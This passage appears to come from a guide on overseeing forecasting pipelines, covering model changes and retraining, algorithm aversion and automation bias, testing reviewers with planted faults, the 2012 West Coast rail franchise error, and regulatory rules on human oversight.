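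Silver then announced that the forecast was "too aggressive" and that his team would switch it to a more conservative setting. It would rely more on races that news organisations had called, and less on inferences from partial counts. The forecast soon favoured the Democrats again, and they won the House. According to *Consistency of Forecasts for the U.S. House of Representatives* (2018), they were on course to gain 39 or 40 seats, almost exactly what FiveThirtyEight had forecast before the vote.

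People had already reacted to the lower figures. The dollar strengthened when the forecast stood at 53.8%, Sengezer (2018) reported in *US midterm elections*. In *2018 Midterm Forecasting model analysis* (2018), Decision Desk HQ, a rival forecaster, blames early Senate results and oversensitive live forecasts for the doubts about the House. Salon argues that people who ignored the live forecasts were better informed than those who watched them.

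#### Whether the change was justified

The Democrats' victory is only weak evidence that the change was right. If the correct probability at the low point was 85% instead of 39%, their victory was only about 2.2 times as likely (85/39). If the Republicans had won, the same change would have looked like an attempt to suppress an unwelcome forecast.

The size of the swing doesn't prove that the model was faulty either. Suppose a calibrated forecast starts at 86% and falls to 39.3% on a share *q* of election nights. The Democrats win 39.3% of those nights and at most all of the others, so

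0.86 ≤ 0.393*q* + (1 − *q*)

which means that *q* can be as high as 23%. Even a fall to 39.3% followed by a Democratic win could happen on up to 9% of nights with a perfectly calibrated model.

Rakich's explanation is better evidence because it identifies a mechanism that someone could check without knowing who would win. FiveThirtyEight could have replayed the counts from earlier elections in the order they arrived and compared the two settings. A setting that makes the live forecast calibrated across many past races would be an improvement whatever happened in 2018.

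The timing counts against the change, though not decisively. Silver had expressed doubt about the setting while the model favoured the Democrats, but the team changed it only after the forecast moved away from what they and most other forecasters expected. If people examine a model only when its output differs from what they expect, their changes will tend to move it towards their own view, even when each change has a good reason. Here, though, the team's expectation came from its own pre-election forecast, which was much better founded than a hunch.

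That night, the team could have shown the forecast under both settings, labelled the live forecast as suspect, or gone back to the pre-election figure until more districts had reported. Any of these choices would have been easier to defend if the team had decided beforehand what would trigger it.

### How often to retrain

Retraining fits the same model to newer data. Each update changes the forecasts and adds some new noise, so how often to retrain is a modelling choice.

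Recent evidence suggests that many pipelines could retrain less often. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) tested global models, which learn from many products at once, on two sales datasets, M5 and VN1. The table shows which retraining intervals gave the best results.

| Type of forecast | M5 | VN1 |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecasts | 3–4 weeks | 8–10 weeks |
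| Probability forecasts | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Probability forecasts needed more frequent updates, probably because a model's uncertainty estimate goes out of date before its central forecast does. Anyone who chooses an update interval by comparing several should confirm it on later data, since the best result will be partly due to luck.

*Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) examined stability, meaning how little forecasts change from one update to the next. Retraining global models less often did not harm stability and sometimes improved it. The trade-off between accuracy and stability was sharper for local models, which each learn from one series. Stability helps people who plan around a forecast, but it doesn't make a forecast good by itself, because a forecast that never changes is perfectly stable even if it is wrong.

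These results come from a particular kind of model, so they shouldn't set the retraining schedule for every pipeline. King and colleagues, for example, had good reason to update their waiting-time curves every night. The invented trust could choose an interval by backtesting several schedules, and could retrain whenever the CUSUM signals as well.

### A procedure for changes

The following steps make it harder to mistake noise for an improvement. The example is the invented trust's proposal to cap the effect of cold at 10%. The effect is currently 5% per degree below zero.

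1. **Decide whether the change is a repair or a new specification.** A repair doesn't have to improve the backtest, and may even make the results worse for a while if an earlier change to the model had compensated for the fault. The cap is a new specification, so it has to earn its place.

2. **Write down the expected effect before running anything.** The invented cap should change nothing on days at −2 °C or warmer. At −10 °C, it should lower a forecast of 300 to 220. If forecasts for mild days change too, the new code has a bug.

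3. **Test the change on periods that nobody used to design it.** If the figure of 10% came from last winter's frost, staff need a different cold spell. At −10 °C, the two invented rules differ by 80 patients, or eight standard deviations, so a single day would be enough to choose between them. At −3 °C they differ by only 10, and the better rule would be closer to the outcome on just 69% of days. Staff should also record how many other versions they tried.

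4. **Run the old and new versions side by side.** The Atlanta Fed did this when it published GDPNow with and without gold. Staff should fix the length of the trial in advance. Small improvements may take too long to confirm. If a change saves 0.3 admissions a day and the daily difference between the two versions' absolute errors has a standard deviation of 3, the trial needs about 780 days to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

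5. **Publish the difference.** Users need to know the date of the change and how much it moved the forecasts, or they may mistake it for a change in the world. Without METR's note in March 2026, for example, readers could have taken a correction of up to 20% for a slowdown in AI progress.

6. **Keep a way back.** The old version should remain ready to run, and staff should write down what would make them return to it. One bad day should not be enough, because switching back after a single error is the funnel mistake again. A CUSUM with a head start would be a better trigger.

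Staff should normally make one change at a time, since two simultaneous changes can hide each other's effects. They should compare each new version with both the original and the previous version. Ten changes that each make the forecast 1% worse could each seem harmless, but together they would make it about 10% worse.

The procedure is too slow when a fault is already producing dangerous forecasts. Staff can then hold the forecast, override it or return to the last good version of the model.

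### Leaving a broken model alone

Fear of over-tuning can lead people to dismiss a meaningful change as noise. Reshef describes both this error and its opposite, treating noise as a meaningful change. In the invented hospital example, the two errors can be equally harmful. A lasting bias of 10 admissions adds 10² to the average squared error, raising it from 100 to 200. Correcting a stable forecast by the full size of each error also raises it from 100 to 200.

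An alarm rarely makes staff certain that the bias is real. Suppose the probability is *p*, the bias is *b* if it exists, and staff shift the forecast by *d*. The expected addition to the squared error is

*p*(*b* − *d*)² + (1 − *p*)*d*²

which is smallest when *d* = *pb*. In the earlier invented example, about 28% of the CUSUM's alarms were false, so *p* was 0.72. If a real bias would be 10, the best temporary shift is about 7. It adds about 20 to the average squared error, compared with 28 for a shift of 10 and 72 for no shift at all. Doing nothing is therefore the worst of the three, even though more than a quarter of the alarms are false.

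Once staff find the cause, they should repair or replace the part responsible and remove the temporary shift. Otherwise, the forecast will contain two corrections for the same bias.

A team can still reasonably leave a known weakness in place for a while, as *The Economist*'s did with its model's narrow tails in 2020. A team that does this should write down a condition for reopening the decision, such as a candidate's chance rising above 95%.

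## Keeping reviewers from trusting the system too much or too little

Human review works only if reviewers trust the system about as much as its accuracy justifies. If they trust it too much, they approve faulty forecasts without reading them, and if they trust it too little, they replace good forecasts with worse ones. Experiments have found both kinds of mistake.

### Losing trust after seeing errors

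*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants in all. In three, participants used application data to forecast how well business students had done. In the other two, they estimated how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model with the same information was more accurate than the participants in all five. Its average error was about 23 percentile points for students, against 27 to 29 for participants, and about four ranks for states, against eight.

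In four of the experiments, the researchers varied whether participants first saw the model's results, a person's results, both or neither. Participants then chose which forecaster would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Seeing a person's larger errors did not significantly reduce the share who chose the person. Among participants who saw the model do better, the drop in choosing the model was statistically significant in only three of the four experiments, so the evidence for them is slightly weaker.

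Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In the largest experiment, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six right. They also expected to get 17 right themselves, but people got two right. Participants had good reason to think less of both forecasters, but seeing errors turned them away only from the model.

Reviewers may also override a good system to appear skilled. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) analyses a worker who sees an algorithm's forecast before making their own, and whose firm judges their skill by the results. A worker who always repeats the algorithm's forecast gives the firm no evidence of skill. An organisation that praises managers for catching the system's mistakes, but never for leaving a good forecast alone, may therefore encourage needless overrides.

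### Letting people make small changes

A later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), tested whether having some control makes people more willing to use an imperfect model. Participants forecast 20 school students' scores on a maths test, and the researchers told them the model's average error was 17.5 percentile points.

| Rule for people who chose the model | First experiment (288 people) | Second experiment (816 people) |
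|---|---|---|
| No changes | 32% chose it | 47% chose it |
| Change any 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |
| Change each forecast by up to 10 points | 76% | 71% |
| Change each forecast by up to 5 points | – | 71% |
| Change each forecast by up to 2 points | – | 68% |

People who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to two points were almost as likely to use it as people who could adjust them by up to ten. Those who could make changes forecast more accurately and earned more than those who could not, because more of them used the model.

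This is compatible with the finding that small overrides are usually a waste of time, because these participants could reject the model altogether, and allowing small changes got them to use it. Such changes reduce accuracy only slightly. If managers at the invented hospital trust moved every forecast by 2 patients at random, the standard deviation of the error would rise only from 10 to 10.2. Where a pipeline publishes automatically and managers already use its forecasts, small overrides aren't needed to win acceptance, and a minimum size for overrides makes more sense.

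### Preferring algorithmic advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Some people read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. The researchers measured how far people moved towards it:

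Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The average was 0.45 for advice labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 for advice labelled as coming from other people. The preference for algorithmic advice also appeared when people forecast song rankings and romantic attraction. This is surprising because *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists subjective tasks among the causes of algorithm aversion.

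Even so, people gave the algorithm's advice too little weight. Someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen person should generally move their own estimate about halfway towards it. This advice was the average of 415 people's guesses, so people should have moved more than halfway. The preference for algorithms also weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who forecast regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than the public did, and were less accurate as a result.

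### Failing to notice the system's mistakes

Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the system gave no warning, or to follow the system when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, finds that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and beginners do this, and practice alone does not prevent it.

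In a well-known 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Participants caught about 82% of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about 33% when it stayed constant. People who had only the gauges to watch did much better. A bed manager who glances at a forecast between phone calls is more like the participants who had several tasks.

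### How these findings fit together

The experiments measured different things. Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm with another adviser before participants had seen either make a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues' main result concerns people who had seen the model make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in that study who had not seen the model's results chose the model more often than the human forecaster. The automation studies measured whether busy people notice a mistake at all.

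One person can therefore show all three patterns. Suppose a manager at the invented hospital trust at first has more confidence in the pipeline than in a colleague's guess. After 100 ordinary forecasts, the manager stops reading them closely and misses one inflated by duplicate records. When the wards turn out to be overstaffed, the manager loses confidence in the pipeline and starts changing sound forecasts.

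*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites evidence that the way the human and the algorithm are described changes how competent each seems, which may explain some of the inconsistent results. *In Praise of Computation* found that people were about equally divided when simply asked to choose between a person and an algorithm, and that many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it. A review process should not assume that people generally distrust algorithms or that they generally trust them.

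### Whether people and AI do better together

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

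When people were more accurate than the AI, combining the two improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations over people alone. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. Most of the experiments involved choosing between options, as in diagnosis or spotting fake reviews, so they are only a rough guide to forecasting. They also rarely included the sudden faults that are the main reason for reviewing a pipeline.

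Later studies with language models are consistent with this. In a diagnosis experiment by Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people forecasting questions. Those who could consult a capable language model were about a quarter more accurate than a control group with a weaker one. The capable model helped about as much when told to be overconfident as when told to forecast well, so it isn't clear what produced the gain. The comparison with the control group also doesn't show whether people improved on the model's own forecasts.

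The models in both studies are now old. The 2024 meta-analysis suggests that routine human changes will make forecasts worse where newer systems are more accurate than people.

#### Weather forecasters and computer guidance

In 1977, Leonard Snellman of the US National Weather Service warned of "meteorological cancer". He feared that weather forecasters would stop practising meteorology and pass on whatever the computer produced. They would then be least able to help on the days when the computer was wrong.

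Forecasters can still improve on a model's forecast, but how much depends on the guidance they start from. David Novak and colleagues (2014) examined two decades of forecasts from the US Weather Prediction Center, which also issued some of the 2021 heatwave forecasts. For heavy rain the next day, its forecasters improved on two American models by 20–40% and on the European model by 5–15%. But they failed to beat the best automated guidance, which combined many model runs and corrected their known biases. Comparing the forecasters only with the raw models would have overstated their usefulness.

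Forecasters improved temperature guidance most when they changed it by at least 8 °F. In demand planning, large overrides also improved forecasts more than small ones.

### Why people miss rare faults

In the invented hospital pipeline, faults occur on 2% of days, or about seven times a year. A reviewer who approves every forecast without looking is right 98% of the time, so overall accuracy is almost useless for measuring the quality of the review.

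People also miss more of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, because they stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

In 1983, Bainbridge described a related problem as an irony of automation. The more work a system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this idea to current AI systems. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one step after another stop paying attention to what they approve. It is a position paper about AI agents, and some of its evidence comes from users'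 own reports, but a manager who clicks "release" on a forecast every morning is doing a similar job.

#### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

The invented trust would have to wait four years to see 30 real faults. By planting faults, it can learn much sooner how many a reviewer catches. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

Suppose the trust plants 30 faults among several hundred invented forecasts and the reviewer catches 18. The detection rate is 60%. The Wilson formula, which works better than simpler ones in small samples, gives the 95% interval for a rate *p* in *n* trials:

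[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 42% to 75%. The trust can be fairly sure that the reviewer misses at least a quarter of such faults, but it can't tell a mediocre reviewer from a fairly good one. To show that a change in procedure had raised detection from 60% to 80%, the trust would need about 80 planted faults before the change and 80 after it.

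The measured detection rate also depends on which faults the trust plants. Suppose the reviewer caught all ten large planted faults, such as a forecast of 300, but only eight of the 20 small ones. Only one real fault in five is that large, so the expected detection rate for real faults is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 40%, or 52%.

A detection rate is informative only alongside a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects every forecast catches every fault. If the reviewer in the invented test also questions 10% of the sound forecasts, that person will question about 40 forecasts in a normal year, and only four will have a fault.

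Someone other than the reviewer should keep the list of planted faults, and the release step must remove the faults automatically so that none reaches a bed manager. Reviewers should know that the trust plants faults, but not when. This may make them more alert than usual, which would improve safety but cause the test to overstate their normal performance.

### Where to spend review time

Reviewers should spend their time where it prevents the most harm per minute. For each group of forecasts, this is roughly

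(chance of a fault × loss if nobody catches it × chance that the reviewer catches it) / minutes per review

The table applies this to an invented retailer.

| Invented group | Chance of a fault | Loss if missed | Chance of catching it | Minutes per review | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, high-value products | 20% | £500 | 60% | 10 | £6.00 |
| Flagged, low-value products | 20% | £20 | 60% | 10 | £0.24 |
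| Unflagged, high-value products | 0.1% | £500 | 30% | 5 | £0.03 |

If a second person rechecked the first group, and their misses were independent of the first reviewer's, they would catch 60% of the 40% of faults that the first reviewer missed. That would prevent a loss of £2.40 a minute, ten times as much as a first look at the low-value products. In practice, the second review will prevent less, because two people using the same screen will miss many of the same faults, as will two models using the same data feed.

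The retailer should still review a small random sample of unflagged forecasts. This will rarely prevent a loss, but it is the only way to find out what the flags miss.

### Remedies

If reviewers write down their own forecast before seeing the system's, the system can't influence it. In the experiment with 288 people, those who saw the model's forecast first ended up about 8 percentile points from it on average, while those who forecast without seeing it differed by about 19. But moving towards the model's forecast made people more accurate, because the model forecast better than they did. An independent estimate is therefore much more useful for detecting faults than for changing the forecast.

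Suppose the invented manager's errors have a standard deviation of 20, the system's errors have a standard deviation of 10, and the two are independent. The gap between their forecasts then has a standard deviation of about 22. If the trust investigates gaps of more than 45, it will get a false alarm about one day in 23 and catch 59% of faults that add 50 patients. This is a reasonable check for a single daily number, but nobody could do it for 10,000 products.

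Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention. The case for this is strong in continuous monitoring, since Mackworth found in the 1940s that people watching for rare signals began to miss more of them within half an hour. It is weaker for a daily review that takes ten minutes. Rotation may still bring a fresh perspective to that review, but each change of reviewer also loses knowledge of what is normal at site A. An overlap of about a week between reviewers would reduce that loss.

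Removing the flags that are nearly always false is probably the easiest improvement. Each remaining flag should show which input moved the forecast and how far. The retailer should then plant errors to check that reviewers catch more faults in total.

*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) suggests that people may abandon algorithms after an error because they expected too much of them. The invented hospital trust could tell managers from the start that the forecast will be off by 10 or more patients on about one day in three. This is worth doing but probably isn't enough, since most participants in the test-score experiments rejected a model they couldn't change even after learning its average error. The 2024 paper also reports that letting users choose between models can increase satisfaction and reduce later adjustments. People often avoid the worst model, though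 they don't always pick the best one.

A reviewer who finds a fault but can't stop the forecast adds nothing until someone else acts. The invented trust should let the reviewer on duty hold a forecast without asking a manager, and should have a replacement ready, such as last week's value with a wider range. Without a replacement, the reviewer has to choose between releasing a doubtful number and releasing none. The trust should also record unnecessary holds without punishing the reviewer, since a reviewer who never holds a sound forecast is probably missing faults.

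### The West Coast rail franchise

Several layers of approval can fail together if each relies on the one below. In August 2012, Britain's Department for Transport chose FirstGroup over Virgin to run trains on the West Coast main line. It cancelled the decision on 3 October, after preparations for Virgin's legal challenge exposed serious mistakes. The government refunded the bidders' costs of about £40 million.

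The bidders had based the payments they promised the government on their forecasts of passenger revenue. To protect taxpayers if revenue fell short, the department required a loan from the winner's parent company, with larger loans for riskier bids. Officials sized the loans with a model of how revenue responds to GDP, which was originally used for another purpose. The model's figures were in constant prices, but officials treated them as cash amounts, which include inflation. With inflation at 3%, for example, £100 in constant prices is £151 in cash after 14 years, so the mistake would make a payment due then look a third too small. Officials also used discretion in setting the loans, which the guidance to bidders did not provide for.

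An inquiry led by Sam Laidlaw, then chief executive of the energy company Centrica, blamed poor planning, unclear responsibilities and weak quality assurance. The department had no outside financial adviser on the project, and warnings did not reach senior decision-makers in time. More signatures would have helped only if one of the signatories had examined the model. A simple metamorphic test might have been enough, such as raising the assumed rate of inflation and checking that the required loans rose in cash terms.

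The Treasury's top official, Nicholas Macpherson, then reviewed modelling across government. His 2013 report counted more than 500 models that important decisions depended on. It recommended that each have a named senior owner and that the amount of checking match the risk. The Treasury's *Aqua Book* (2015) turned these recommendations into guidance. It separates verification, which checks whether a model meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the model suits its purpose. Verification can catch a confusion between constant prices and cash, but officials may still be using a verified model for the wrong job, which only validation can find.

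### What official rules ask of reviewers

Bank regulators have the most developed rules. The current US guidance dates from April 2026. The 2011 version called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people with enough knowledge to find a model's weaknesses, enough independence to report them, and enough influence to get them corrected. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority uses the same idea in its principles, which took effect in May 2024 and include continuing, independent validation of models. The principles apply to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. These rules cover a bank's forecasts of loan losses, for example, but not forecasts by hospitals or retailers.

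Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI to build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. It also explicitly requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

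These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Most forecasting pipelines will probably remain outside Article 14 even then. The list covers systems that score individuals' creditworthiness or triage emergency patients, but not forecasts of a hospital's total admissions. A forecast of electricity demand would count only if it served as a safety component of the grid. An organisation outside the rules can still adopt their most useful requirement, that reviewers have the skill and the power to intervene.

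### Whether required review gives false assurance

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they make matters worse, because people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them and having the policies makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, share part of this concern, warning that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it.

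For example, suppose automatic checks stop 70% of the invented trust's seven faults a year, so that about two get through. A reviewer who catches 60% of those would leave fewer than one. But if the trust switched off the automatic checks because a person now reads every forecast, about three faults a year would get through, making the forecasts less safe than they were without a reviewer.

Review can still be worthwhile, but this argument is a reason not to assume that it works. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also distinguish reviewing single outputs as they appear from monitoring many over time, which can reveal problems that no single output shows. People have to do both, because automatic checks can't distinguish every fault from a real surge.

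Green proposes that an agency should have to show that oversight works before relying on it. That seems right, and it is not difficult for forecasting, because someone can plant faults and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers at the invented trust catch only a few of the small planted faults, the trust should rely on them only for large faults, look for an automatic check that finds the small ones, and stop telling bed managers that a person has checked every forecast.
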